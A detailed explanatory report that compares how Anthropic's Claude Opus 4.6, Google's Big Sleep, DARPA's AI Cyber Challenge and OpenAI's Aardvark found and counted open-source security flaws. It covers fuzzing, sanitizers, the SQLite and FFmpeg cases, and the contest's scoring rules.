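# Claude Opus 4.6's open-source bug findings compared with Google Big Sleep, DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge and OpenAI Aardvark

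## Software flaws, and the ways of finding and counting them

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its language model Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 high-severity security flaws in open-source software, the freely published code that most commercial and government systems rely on. Earlier efforts had reported far fewer: 20 for Big Sleep, a Google project; 18 for the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA; and 10 for Aardvark, a tool from OpenAI. The four groups may not have counted the same thing. Google counted flaws it had reported, and OpenAI counted flaws that had received a public identifier. The DARPA contestants found their 18 incidentally, since their main task was to find flaws that the organisers had planted. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues, who ran Anthropic's search, counted flaws they had "found and validated", and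 they had only begun to report them.

### What a vulnerability is

A bug is any error in a program. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to do harm. This invented C function, which prints a greeting, contains a common kind:

```c
void greet(const char *name) {
    char buf[8];
    strcpy(buf, name);
    printf("Hello, %s\n", buf);
}
```

The second line sets aside a buffer of eight bytes. `strcpy` then copies the name into it, stopping only at the zero byte that marks the end of a C string. "Alice" takes six bytes, counting the zero, and fits. A 40-letter name runs past the end of the buffer and overwrites whatever the program stored next to it, which can include the address where the program will continue once the function finishes. An attacker who chooses the letters carefully can replace that address and control what the program does next. This is a buffer overflow, the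 textbook case of memory corruption, in which a program reads or writes memory that it should not. Buffer overflows are common in C and C++ because neither language checks buffer bounds by default.

Whether `greet` is a vulnerability depends on the rest of the program. It is one if the name arrives over the network. If the function only ever receives the fixed name "Alice", the code is bad but harmless. Many real cases fall between these two, and competent people disagree about them. In practice, the maintainers, who look after an open-source project and decide which fixes go in, settle the matter. A vulnerability they do not yet know about is a zero-day.

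A machine can confirm memory corruption by running the program on the bad input and checking whether it touches forbidden memory. Logic flaws produce no such signal, because the program doesn't crash and the code does exactly what its author wrote. For example, a web shop might show invoice 1042 to anyone who types that number into the address bar. To see the flaw, someone has to know that invoices are private, and the program may not state that anywhere. In a real case, the security company Trail of Bits reported that go-jose, a library for signed tokens, accepted signatures made with weaker cryptographic curves than their labels called for.

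Programmers can expose some logic errors by writing tests for the rules the code should follow. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a test that checks whether a checksum function returns the right answer, but adds that common practice still relies on crashes to detect bugs. Carlini and colleagues searched mainly for memory corruption for this reason, so most of Anthropic's 500 findings belong to the class of flaw that is easiest to confirm. This class also matters because, according to Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *SoK*, memory corruption in browser code accounts for 67% of the exploit chains that researchers have observed in real attacks on consumer devices.

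### Fuzzers and sanitizers

Long before language models, developers automated the search for such flaws with fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. The documentation of *libFuzzer*, a widely used fuzzer from the LLVM compiler project, describes how coverage-guided fuzzing works. A programmer writes a fuzz target, a short function that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the code under test. The fuzzer starts from a corpus of sample inputs, such as a few small image files. It takes one, changes it at random (flips a bit, deletes a byte, splices in part of another file) and runs the target on the result. Counters that the compiler added to the code record which parts ran. If the input reached new code, the fuzzer adds it to the corpus for further mutation. When the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the input that caused the crash as a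 proof of concept, a file that anyone can run the program on to see the flaw.

LLVM's toy fuzzing example crashes only on the input "HI!". A blind guess of three bytes has one chance in about 16.8 million of being right. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps any input that reaches a new line of code, so it can find and keep an input that begins with H, then one that begins with HI. In LLVM's sample run, the last progress report before the crash is at input 1,832.

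Looking only for crashes misses many memory errors. If `greet` receives an eight-letter name, it writes nine bytes, including the zero byte, into a space of eight. The extra byte may land somewhere unimportant, and the program carries on. Developers can detect such errors by building a sanitizer, a set of extra checks, into a test copy of the program. *AddressSanitizer* (Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, 2012) describes the best-known one. This sanitizer puts a forbidden strip, called a redzone, around each object in memory. It also keeps a table, called the shadow memory, with one byte for every eight bytes of the program's memory. Before each read or write, extra code divides the address by eight, adds a fixed offset and looks up the entry there. Zero means that all eight bytes are usable, a number k from 1 to 7 means that only the first k are, and a negative number means that none are.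 In `greet`, the ninth byte falls in a redzone, so the test copy stops and reports where the error occurred. The sanitizer also quarantines memory that the program has released and keeps it marked as forbidden, so that it can catch later uses of it. These checks slow a program by 73% on average and multiply its memory use by 3.4, which is tolerable in testing.

Serebryany and colleagues write that AddressSanitizer has no false positives. This is very useful for AI bug-hunting, because if a model's input triggers a report, the memory error exists, however muddled the model's reasoning was, though an attacker may not be able to exploit it. The absence of a report is weak evidence that the code has no memory errors. A write to position 500 of a 100-byte array can skip the redzone and land inside another valid object, and freed memory can leave quarantine before the program wrongly accesses it.

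Fuzzers have larger gaps, many of which have mundane causes. GStreamer, which many Linux desktops use to open video files, had been under continuous fuzzing for seven years when an auditor at GitHub found 29 new vulnerabilities in it in December 2024. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* explains that they were missed because the project had only two active fuzzers, which together reached about 19% of its code. By comparison, OpenSSL, the encryption library, had 139 fuzzers. Zheng and colleagues found similar problems in browsers, where vendors had misconfigured their fuzzers, oversimplified the harnesses (the code that connects a fuzzer to its target) or never written them.

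Even full coverage does not guarantee that a fuzzer will find every flaw. GitHub gives the example of a web server that divides by zero only if a client sends a padding value of exactly 4,312. The fuzzer ran that function 1,910 times without triggering the error. Fuzzers also cap the size of inputs and cut off slow runs to save time, so they can miss flaws like one in the library libxml2 that needs an input of more than two gigabytes. Anthropic said that some of the 500 flaws it found had survived years of fuzzing. Such a claim is impressive only if the fuzzer was reaching the flawed code.

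The usual benchmark for automated bug-finding is OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that has run since 2016. It builds open-source projects, fuzzes them continuously and files a report when something crashes. Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2026), in *Does Programming Language Matter?*, counted 1,311 projects under test in September 2025. By May 2025, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page, the service had helped to identify and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects, or roughly 1,500 vulnerabilities a year. Anthropic's 500 would be about a third of a year's work for OSS-Fuzz, but the comparison is rough. It understates Anthropic's share because Google's total includes flaws of every severity and Anthropic's includes only high-severity ones. It also overstates that share because Google counts flaws that have been fixed, while the first patches for Anthropic's findings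 were just starting to land.

### What an agent does differently

An agent is a language model that repeatedly uses tools and reads their results until it finishes a task. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, described a typical set of tools for finding software flaws. A code browser shows the source of any function and where it is used. A debugger runs the program on an input the agent chooses, pauses it at a given line and shows the variables. A Python interpreter lets the agent do arithmetic and build complicated inputs. When the agent reports success, a separate controller checks whether the program crashed. The code, prompts and tools around the model are called its scaffold.

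An agent examining `greet` could read the `strcpy` line, look up what calls the function and find, for example, that the name comes from a login message. It could then write and run a script that builds a login message with a 40-letter name and a correct checksum. If the program rejects the message, the agent can use the error text to revise its next attempt. A fuzzer first has to produce a valid message by chance, and *Orion* (2025) lists checksums and comparisons with constants among the things that random mutation rarely gets past. An agent can also use variant analysis, which starts from a flaw that the maintainers have already fixed and looks for similar ones that they missed. Fuzzing and agent-based search overlap, since an agent can run a fuzzer as one of its tools, and Anthropic's had fuzzers available.

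The scaffold can change the result as much as the model does. On buffer-overflow tasks from Meta's CyberSecEval 2 test set, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 in the original trial, where it had to answer immediately without showing any reasoning. When Glazunov and Brand gave the same model their tools, it scored 0.71 with one attempt and 1.00 with ten. So when one effort reports more flaws than another, it may have had a better model, better tools or more attempts.

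Agents can also report flaws that they never triggered. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) says that purely agentic scanners often have a high rate of false positives, while OSS-Fuzz has a rate near zero. Kilian and Ingram work for Google and were announcing an addition to OSS-Fuzz, but the difference makes sense because a fuzzer reports a flaw only after finding an input that crashes the program.

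### The stages of a finding

After a model flags a possible flaw, the finding must pass through several stages before the program is fixed, and most findings don't get that far. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Stage | What has happened | Findings left |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | The model has named a suspected flaw | 1,000 |
| Reproduced | An input triggers it in a test copy | 500 |
| Judged real | A reviewer agrees that it is a vulnerability and no duplicate | 300 |
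| Rated for severity | Someone has estimated the harm; these came out high or critical | 200 |
| Reported | The maintainer has the report | 150 |
| Acknowledged | The maintainer has answered | 100 |
| Patched | A fix is in the project's code | 70 |
| Given an identifier | A public catalogue lists the flaw | 50 |

The finder can truthfully announce 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, 200 validated high-severity ones, or 50 with identifiers. Identifiers come mostly from the CVE programme, the standard public catalogue, or from GitHub's security advisories, whose identifiers begin with GHSA. The later counts depend on maintainers' time as much as on the finder's skill. In the invented search, the 50 could rise to 150 over the next year without anyone finding new vulnerabilities.

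The stages themselves are loosely defined. Anthropic (2026) defines the true positive rate for its later bug-finding programme as the share of findings reviewed by outside security firms that turned out to be real. This includes duplicates, so ten reports of one real flaw would count as ten true positives. In November 2026 Anthropic lowered three of its published totals, mainly because many reported findings had turned out to duplicate its other findings. Severity is even less settled, as Anthropic records up to three ratings for a finding, from the model, the security firm and the maintainer.

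In November 2026, the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, received a batch of such findings from an Anthropic scanning service they had signed up for. The email's subject line described them as 45 security vulnerabilities. Curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 36 were "just bugs" and three were not bugs at all. The last had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described. The batch can therefore be counted as 45 reports, 41 flaws or five vulnerabilities. Stenberg thought the reports were good but should not all have been called vulnerabilities. He also notes that curl had recently raised its bar for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, which accounts for part of the drop from 45 to five.

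Other programmes show similar drops. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft that turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked reports for six projects. In August 2026 Trail of Bits listed 2,036 potential bugs it had reported across 70 codebases. Maintainers had merged fixes for 466 of them.

### Scale, autonomy and verification

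A fair comparison of the four efforts needs three axes. The first is scale, which covers how many flaws an effort found, the stage at which it counted them, their class and severity, and how much code it searched, where the finder discloses this.

How autonomous a bug-finding effort is depends on which steps people did. Before the search, they may choose the project, build the test copy, write the scaffold or supply an old flaw as a starting point. Afterwards, they may discard wrong findings, write the reports and fix the code. An effort can automate some of these steps and still require much manual work on others. Carlini and colleagues gave Claude no special instructions for the search and had it sort and de-duplicate the crashes it found, but human researchers validated every vulnerability and wrote the first patches by hand.

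Verification covers who checked a finding, how they checked it and what the public can inspect. The checker may be the finder, a hired firm, the maintainer or a contest organiser. Organisers who plant flaws in a program know where those flaws are, so they can measure recall, the share of the known flaws that a system finds. In ordinary software nobody knows how many flaws there are, so a count of 500 could be most of them or a small fraction.

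The public usually has to wait to inspect findings. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maintainer privately and publishes the details only after a fix or a deadline, often 90 days, so outsiders may have only a handful of examples to examine on the day of an announcement. Anthropic's later programme partly addresses this by publishing a hash of each finding, a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from the full text. When the text is published, a matching hash shows that Anthropic had written it by the time the hash appeared and has not changed it since. Someone still has to check the finding itself to establish whether the flaw is real.

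## Google's Big Sleep: one SQLite flaw in 2024, twenty reports in 2025

In June 2024, Glazunov and Brand described Project Naptime, which Google's Project Zero had been building since mid-2023. It included a code browser, a debugger and a Python interpreter. The researchers wanted it mainly for variant analysis.

Naptime's fourth tool, the reporter, let the agent claim success or give up. The team compiled its targets with AddressSanitizer so that the controller could also confirm memory errors that would not otherwise crash the program. Glazunov and Brand had hoped that a model would weigh several theories about a flaw within one run. This proved very inefficient, so they started many independent runs of up to 16 steps each. The controller checked every claim automatically, so failed runs used computing time but nobody had to review them.

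### Naptime's scores on CyberSecEval 2

Naptime's perfect score on Meta's buffer-overflow tests doesn't show how much each part of the system contributed. A second group of tests, "advanced memory corruption", is more informative. The best model in Meta's own trial had scored 0.24 on it, and GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.76 with Naptime and 20 attempts. Glazunov and Brand noticed that many of the test programs contained a shortcut. One function stopped the program whenever it met an unexpected character, so a model could cause a crash with something like a stray question mark, and a crash alone didn't show that it had found the memory flaw. After they removed that check and reran the tests, GPT-4 Turbo fell to 0.55, and the top score was 0.58, from Google's own Gemini 1.5 Pro.

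The corrected tests also allow a rough separation of the sanitizer, the extra attempts and the tools:

| Setup | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt, one attempt | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Meta's prompt with AddressSanitizer, one attempt | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Meta's prompt with AddressSanitizer, 20 attempts | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, one attempt | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 0.55 | 0.58 |

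The sanitizer alone roughly doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score, although the question was the same. After that, more attempts at Meta's prompt added little. With a single attempt, Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with Naptime's tools than without them, and the tools helped only over many runs. Weaker models struggled to chain tool calls. Scores also depended on the prompt's wording. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model, scored 0.26 on the buffer-overflow tests with 20 attempts, and up to 0.72 once the prompt included a sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability.

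Each test program was short, was guaranteed to contain a flaw and took its input in an obvious way. In real software, Glazunov and Brand wrote, much of the work is finding the right place to look and understanding what an attacker can control. They thought such tools needed substantial progress before they could make much difference to security researchers' daily work.

### The SQLite flaw of October 2024

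Within months, Naptime had grown into Big Sleep, a joint project with Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. In its first extensive trial on real software, Big Sleep found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used open-source database engine. The team chose SQLite because Team Atlanta, a contestant in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, had found a less serious bug in it earlier that year.

Google Project Zero published an unusually detailed account of the search. The researchers collected recent commits (recorded changes to SQLite's code) and removed the trivial ones by hand. For each remaining commit, they gave the agent the commit message and the diff, which lists the lines added and removed, and asked it to search the current code for related problems that the change might have left unfixed. The team thought this suited the models of the time better than an open-ended search, because the agent could start from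 the concrete theory that there may be another bug similar to the earlier one nearby.

The successful run used Gemini 1.5 Pro and started from a large change to the way SQLite plans queries on virtual tables. A virtual table looks like any other table to the user, but code produces its rows on request. The agent guessed that SQLite might mishandle constraints, the conditions in the WHERE part of a query, and named two functions to examine. After some reading, it modified a test based on the commit and ran it. The test failed at once because it needed an extension that the researchers had not compiled into their copy.

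The agent worked out from the error message that it needed a different virtual table, and it searched the source code for built-in ones. It found several and chose `generate_series`, which produces a run of numbers such as 1 to 10. Its plan was still vague at this point: write some query on that table that might trigger incorrect constraint handling. The program did crash, but from a slightly different bug than the one the agent had been chasing. Only after the crash did the agent explain the cause properly and write a query aimed straight at it:

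```sql
SELECT * FROM generate_series(1,10,1) WHERE ROWID = 1;
```

ROWID is a number that identifies each row. SQLite numbers a table's ordinary columns from zero, and since ROWID is not one of them, the code marks a condition on it with the special column number −1. The function that plans queries on `generate_series` forgot about this case. It subtracts 1 from the column number and uses the result as a position in a small array, where it expects 0, 1 or 2. In simplified form:

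```c
int aIdx[7];
int iCol = column - 1;   /* for ROWID: -1 - 1 = -2 */
aIdx[iCol] = i;          /* writes below the array */
```

Each entry takes four bytes, so position −2 lies eight bytes below the start of the array. When the team tested a release build, half of a pointer happened to sit there, and the program would follow that damaged pointer on its next pass through the loop. The team considered this likely to be exploitable. The agent's own copy never got that far, because it included debug assertions, checks that stop a test build when something impossible happens, and one of these caught the bad position before the write. So the agent found a failed check and explained it well, while the account of what an attacker might gain in the released program seems to come from the human researchers. (The agent's explanation also listed two of the table's columns in the wrong order, which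 made no difference to the crash.)

Google reported the flaw in early October 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release. Google Project Zero believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding a previously unknown, exploitable memory-safety flaw in widely used software. Team Atlanta's system had already found an unknown bug in SQLite, but it was a null-pointer dereference, which usually just crashes the program.

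A one-line query that anyone can run is about the strongest possible evidence that the flaw existed. There is less evidence about how well the agent searches, because the team did not report how many commits it tried or how many runs found nothing. The successful run also involved some luck, since the agent might never have turned to `generate_series` if the missing extension had been there. The model also had an advantage that it would not have had with an obscure program, because its training had plainly covered SQLite well. In several runs it went straight to `generate_series` without looking up which virtual tables existed, and the researchers remarked that it seemed to know a lot more about SQLite than they did.

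Existing fuzzers had missed the flaw, even though one short query can trigger it, partly because they were not testing the vulnerable code. OSS-Fuzz was testing SQLite without the `generate_series` extension, and another fuzzing setup used an older version of the function that did not have the flaw. The team therefore ran its own test with AFL, a coverage-guided fuzzer, on the same command-line program it had given the agent. The researchers first confirmed that the sample inputs contained the words `generate_series` and `rowid`. AFL had not found the flaw after 150 CPU-hours.

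They then tried to help the fuzzer, for example by adding the keywords to its dictionary, and concluded that it would find the flaw quickly only if its samples already included something very close to the crashing query. A query with a condition on ROWID runs mostly the same code as one with a condition on an ordinary column, so code coverage gave the fuzzer little basis for keeping the more promising input.

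That result is weaker than it sounds, because AFL changes bytes more or less blindly and SQLite rejects most randomly altered queries before much of its code runs. In late 2024, Google Project Zero called its results highly experimental and thought that a fuzzer built specifically for the target would probably be at least as effective at finding vulnerabilities. The team claimed only that its agent might find a different set of flaws.

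### CVE-2025-6965: a flaw that attackers already knew

The next case Google publicised was also in SQLite, and it involved much more human help. In *A summer of security*, Walker (2025), Google's president of global affairs, announced on 15 July that Big Sleep had discovered a critical SQLite flaw that was known only to attackers and at risk of being exploited. Walker said Google believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an effort to exploit a vulnerability in the wild.

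The announcement mentioned that the agent had worked from threat intelligence, and a Google spokesperson gave Recorded Future News more detail. According to The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*, Google's threat intelligence group had seen traces of attackers preparing to use a zero-day but couldn't tell what the vulnerability was. The group passed its limited indicators to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to isolate the flaw. Google would not identify the attackers or describe the indicators.

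How impressive this is depends almost entirely on those indicators. If they showed little more than that the flaw was somewhere in SQLite, the agent did most of the searching itself, but if they included a piece of the attackers' query, a competent person could perhaps have found the flaw in an afternoon. Joyce (2025), who runs Google's threat intelligence group, said in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that a human in Big Sleep's place would have had to pore over two different versions of the source code. That sounds like a comparison of old and new code, which is close to what the agent had done in 2024, but it doesn't show how narrow the search was. SecurityWeek asked Google for technical details at the time, and Google refused (*Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*).

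Google's accounts of the discovery also differed. Walker wrote that the Big Sleep agent had discovered the flaw. The official entry, MITRE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), lists the finder as Vlad Stolyarov of Google's Threat Analysis Group, "with assistance from Google Big Sleep". Google issued that identifier, and the entry became public on the same day as Walker's post. The entry is probably the better guide to who did what, since security researchers take such credits seriously. It also gives the flaw a severity score of 7.2, which counts as high, whereas Walker and Joyce both called it critical.

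The technical details came out later. *SQLite*, a message to a security mailing list (Coopersmith, 2025), compared Google's report of 25 August with the much milder description from SQLite's developers. The flaw concerns aggregate queries, which compute values such as sums and averages. SQLite keeps a running number for the columns that such a query mentions. If there are more than 32,767 of them, the program converts that number from 32 bits to a signed 16-bit integer, which is too small to hold it, and the result is negative. The program then uses the negative number as a position in an array. According to Google, this leads to writes outside the array and may let an attacker run code remotely. SQLite's developers mentioned only a read past the end of an array, and only by an attacker who can already feed arbitrary SQL into the application, which few applications allow on purpose.

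The flaw was real, and SQLite's developers fixed it within about two days of Google's report. The claim that Google foiled an attack is much harder to check. SecurityWeek pointed out that the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, which is known to be incomplete, contained no SQLite flaws. According to the MITRE entry, CISA, the agency behind that catalogue, still listed only a proof of concept for this flaw in April 2026. But we would expect to see no attacks whether Google had stopped them in time or the attackers had never got their exploit working.

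"Found by AI" therefore has a narrower meaning here than it did in 2024. The flaw was a zero-day, but someone else had found it first, and Google's analysts noticed that person's preparations and pointed the agent towards the target. This is useful for defenders, but it is little evidence of how many flaws Big Sleep could find by itself.

### The first twenty reports

On 4 August 2025, Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security, announced that the company had reported "the first 20 vulnerabilities" discovered with Big Sleep, as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Google’s AI Agent ‘Big Sleep’ Flags 20 Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*. They cannot have been the first, because SQLite's developers had already fixed two earlier ones and the 20 were still unfixed.

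The batch covered a wider range of software than the SQLite work. iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI* lists a graphics engine, an image converter, a multimedia framework, printer filters, a JavaScript engine, an XML transformation tool and the Redis database. Most of these programs read complicated files or code that may come from untrusted sources, so they are natural targets for this kind of search. Another Google executive, Royal Hansen, said that the flaws came from a large-scale run of the agent.

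Google spokesperson Kimberly Samra told TechCrunch that the agent found and reproduced each vulnerability without human intervention, and that a human expert then reviewed it before Google reported it, according to Slashdot's *Google Says Its AI-Based Bug Hunter Found 20 Security Vulnerabilities*. This is a bigger claim of autonomy than Google made for either SQLite flaw. The statement doesn't cover who chose the projects, built the test copies and supplied any old flaws or commits as starting points, or how many of the agent's findings the experts rejected. Getting 20 good findings after rejecting two would be a very different achievement from getting them after rejecting 2,000.

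All 20 findings had the same priority for fixing, P2, but iTnews reported that their possible impact ranged from low to high. The Redis flaw had medium impact. Anthropic itself rated all 500 of its findings high-severity, so fewer than 20 of Google's are comparable.

However, 20 was the count on a single day. Walker had promised that Google would list every publicly disclosed Big Sleep finding on an issue tracker, and more followed quickly. On 20 August, Google reported the FFmpeg flaw behind the dispute described below, so that flaw cannot have been among the 20. By November, Big Sleep had 13 findings in FFmpeg alone, according to *DevSecConflict* (Paxton-Fear, 2025). Google also says that Big Sleep found bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine and graphics code during 2025, and that the company built newer agents for the browser in 2026. Comparing 20 with Anthropic's 500 therefore sets an early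 Big Sleep count against a figure announced six months later.

### FFmpeg and the 1995 game

FFmpeg, the multimedia framework on iTnews's list, decodes video in Chrome, Firefox, YouTube, VLC and many other products. Volunteers write almost all of it, and they were already under strain when Big Sleep's reports began to arrive. Niedermayer (2025), in *fuzzer and security issues*, told fellow FFmpeg developers on 8 August that OSS-Fuzz had 17 open security vulnerabilities listed for the project, some of which already had fixes. He wrote that new issues were coming in faster and that Big Sleep was now sending "fully AI" generated reports too. The stream of security issues was one reason FFmpeg's next major version was late. Google also runs OSS-Fuzz, so much of the volunteers' security work came from one company.

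The flaw that caused the public row was in FFmpeg's decoder for a format that the games company LucasArts used in the 1990s. Files in this format can store a frame and recall it later. For some older files, FFmpeg kept the stored frame undecoded and decoded it again at each recall. Before decoding, it edited the frame's screen position in the stored copy, and afterwards it restored the old position. Decoding could release the memory that held the stored copy, and FFmpeg would then write the four bytes of the old position into the released memory, a type of memory corruption called a use-after-free.

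Niedermayer (2025), in *[PATCH] ff-tmp-sanm-unhack (PR #20306)*, submitted a fix on 21 August, the day after Google's report. The fix passes the position separately instead of editing the stored frame, and decodes from a temporary copy. Niedermayer credited Big Sleep as the finder and listed three sample files that triggered the problem, so there was no dispute over whether the flaw existed.

About two months later, FFmpeg's developers objected to the work that such reports create. The project's account on X called the finding "CVE slop" and noted that it affected the first 10 to 20 frames of Rebel Assault II, a game from 1995. *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"* (Rudra, 2025) describes how the developers asked whether it was fair for trillion-dollar companies to run AI over "people's hobby code" and then expect volunteers to fix what it found. They wanted Google to send patches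 with its reports, or money. Slashdot's *FFmpeg To Google* summed up their position as fund us or stop sending bugs. It also mentioned Nick Wellnhofer, who had resigned as maintainer of libxml2, a library that every major browser uses, because handling security reports without pay had become unsustainable.

Google's disclosure policy made the volunteers angrier. Under a trial that Willis (2025) announced in July, Google publicly names the project and product within about a week of reporting a flaw, and says when the deadline for fixing it expires. The usual 90-day deadline still applies, and if the project meets it, Google allows a further 30 days for users to install the patch. Willis argued that the early notice would increase transparency, and the trial explicitly covered Big Sleep. The notice doesn't describe the flaw, so it gives attackers little help, but it does make the volunteers'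 deadline public.

Paxton-Fear, in an article sponsored by the security company Semgrep, argues for deadlines more generally. Before they became normal, software makers could leave a serious flaw unfixed for years, until criminals exploited it. A deadline pushes them to act, and if they don't, users at least learn that they should stop relying on the product. She also points out that Big Sleep's reports were genuine, unlike the invented ones that people with chatbots were sending to other projects. This seems right, but it doesn't answer FFmpeg's complaint. A genuine report takes up a volunteer's free time just as a false one does, and Google, which relies heavily on FFmpeg, could afford to pay for the fix. However, FFmpeg refuses AI-generated code, so Google would have had to assign engineers to learn a decoder for a thirty-year-old game instead of having its agent write the patches.

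The two sides also disagreed about how much the flaw mattered, and the volunteers' case is weaker than the joke about Rebel Assault makes it seem. OSV's *CVE-2025-59734* (2025) rates the flaw 8.7, or high. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2025-59734 FFmpeg*, an attacker can trigger it as soon as FFmpeg probes a file to see whether it is in the LucasArts format. The flaw can therefore affect anyone whose software passes unknown files to a copy of FFmpeg with this decoder enabled, even if they have no interest in old games. Paxton-Fear, who thought the flaw had little impact because so few people use the format, does not address this point.

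Despite the flaw's high rating, the security team of Ubuntu, a Linux distribution, marked it "ignored" for six releases, including the widely used 22.04 and 24.04. According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-59734*, the changes needed to fix it were too intrusive.

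## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, August 2024 to August 2025

Google has not disclosed how many of Big Sleep's searches found nothing. The AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA ran with the US health research agency ARPA-H, produced a much fuller record because the organisers planted most of the flaws and counted both correct and incorrect submissions.

A semifinal in August 2024 cut the field from forty-two teams to seven. Each finalist received $2 million and had a year to improve its cyber reasoning system, a fully automatic program that finds, proves and patches flaws. DARPA announced the final results on 8 August 2025. The most thorough account of the final is *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), who had access to the organisers' database and the code of all seven systems. They are not neutral observers, because many of them belonged to the winning Team Atlanta,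 including its leader, Taesoo Kim. These members also co-wrote *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the team's report on its own system.

### The rules of the final

The final lasted about 143 hours. The organisers made 48 challenges with 63 planted flaws from 24 open-source projects in C or Java, such as curl, the network analyser Wireshark and Apache's PDFBox. Systems had 12 hours to search a whole codebase in a full scan and six hours to check a new change to the code in a delta scan. The changes that contained planted flaws ranged from 163 to 1,407 lines. Eight challenges had no planted flaws, and the organisers included them only to see whether the systems would find real ones.

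Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credits. Once the round began, teams could not touch their systems, which also had to write and test their own patches, so the contest required more autonomy than Google has claimed for Big Sleep. But the organisers chose the projects and supplied working builds and fuzzing harnesses from OSS-Fuzz, so no system had to work out how to feed inputs to the code.

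In DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast episode, programme manager Andrew Carney said that no person or model had seen the planted flaws before. The organisers wrote most of them by hand, using old flaws as inspiration. In *AIxCC curl details* (2025), Stenberg, curl's lead developer, examined the six planted in curl and found them "rather straight forward". In one, curl copies the contents of a web server's X-Powered-By header into a 64-byte buffer without checking the length. Three others misuse a null pointer in the code for made-up protocols. Stenberg suspected that many current tools would find such flaws, although he had not looked closely at the other projects.

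Two of those three null-pointer flaws were not triggered by any team, though. Zhang and colleagues explain that an input could reach the faulty line only if it satisfied cryptographic steps such as AES encryption, and that language models kept getting these computations wrong. A programmer can see the flaw by reading the code, but the contest mainly rewarded inputs that triggered flaws and patches that fixed them.

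The systems could earn points in four ways:

| Submission | Content | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | An input that triggers the flaw | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | A fix that leaves the program working | 3 to 6 |
| Assessment | A verdict on whether a static analyser's report of a flaw is right | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle | A claim that certain proofs, patches and reports concern the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

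A static analyser is a tool that looks for suspicious code without running it. The points for proofs, patches and assessments fell steadily to half their initial value at the deadline. For example, a system that proved and patched a flaw halfway through the allotted time got 1.5 points for the proof and 4.5 for the patch. Bundling the two correctly earned another 3 points, half their combined score. If any link in a bundle was wrong, the system lost the bundle's points instead of gaining them.

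The organisers also penalised inaccuracy by multiplying a system's score on each challenge by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of its counted submissions that were right. A system that was right 90% of the time lost almost none of its points. At 50% it lost about 6%, at 40% about 13%, and at 20% about 41%. Wrong submissions included proofs that the organisers could not reproduce and patches that failed to stop any proof. A patch also counted as wrong if a smaller set of patches already covered the same flaws. Duplicate proofs carried no accuracy penalty, so systems could submit each proof as soon as they had it.

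This penalty is lenient, because few maintainers would think reports kept 94% of their value if half of them were wrong.

### From source code to accepted patch

Trail of Bits' *Buttercup is now open source* (2025) outlines how the runner-up's system works, and Zhang and colleagues describe it in more detail. Suppose the organisers send Buttercup the change to curl that introduces the X-Powered-By flaw.

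1. Buttercup downloads the code and builds it both with and without sanitizers.
2. It starts fuzzing. Curl's harness expects a series of records, each with a type, a length and a value, which random changes easily break. A language model therefore writes a short Python program that produces well-formed inputs, perhaps including a server reply with a 200-letter X-Powered-By header. Buttercup adds these inputs to the fuzzer's corpus. Another agent tries to write an input that triggers a flaw directly.
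3. One of the inputs overflows the buffer, and AddressSanitizer stops the program. Buttercup saves the input as a proof of vulnerability, compares the crash with earlier ones to remove duplicates, and submits the proof.
4. Several agents share the patching. One works out the root cause, and others choose a strategy and write the fix, which here could be a length check before the copy.
5. Buttercup rebuilds curl, runs up to 15 proofs per sanitizer against the patched version and then runs the project's own tests. If something fails, a further agent studies the failure and advises on the next attempt.
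6. Before submitting the patch, Buttercup works out the smallest set of patches that covers all the proofs it has, because surplus patches would count as wrong.

The organisers then tested the patch against their own proofs and those that all seven teams had submitted for that flaw. If another team had found a second way to overflow the buffer and the patch did not stop it, the patch failed. An accepted patch is therefore better evidence than one that only its author has tested.

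### Fuzzing and language models in the top three systems

All seven systems used both fuzzers and language models, but in very different proportions. Trail of Bits built Buttercup around fuzzing and fixed workflows, and used models only where traditional tools fell short. The team avoided the most expensive reasoning models because it thought cheaper ones could handle the work if it was split into small enough tasks.

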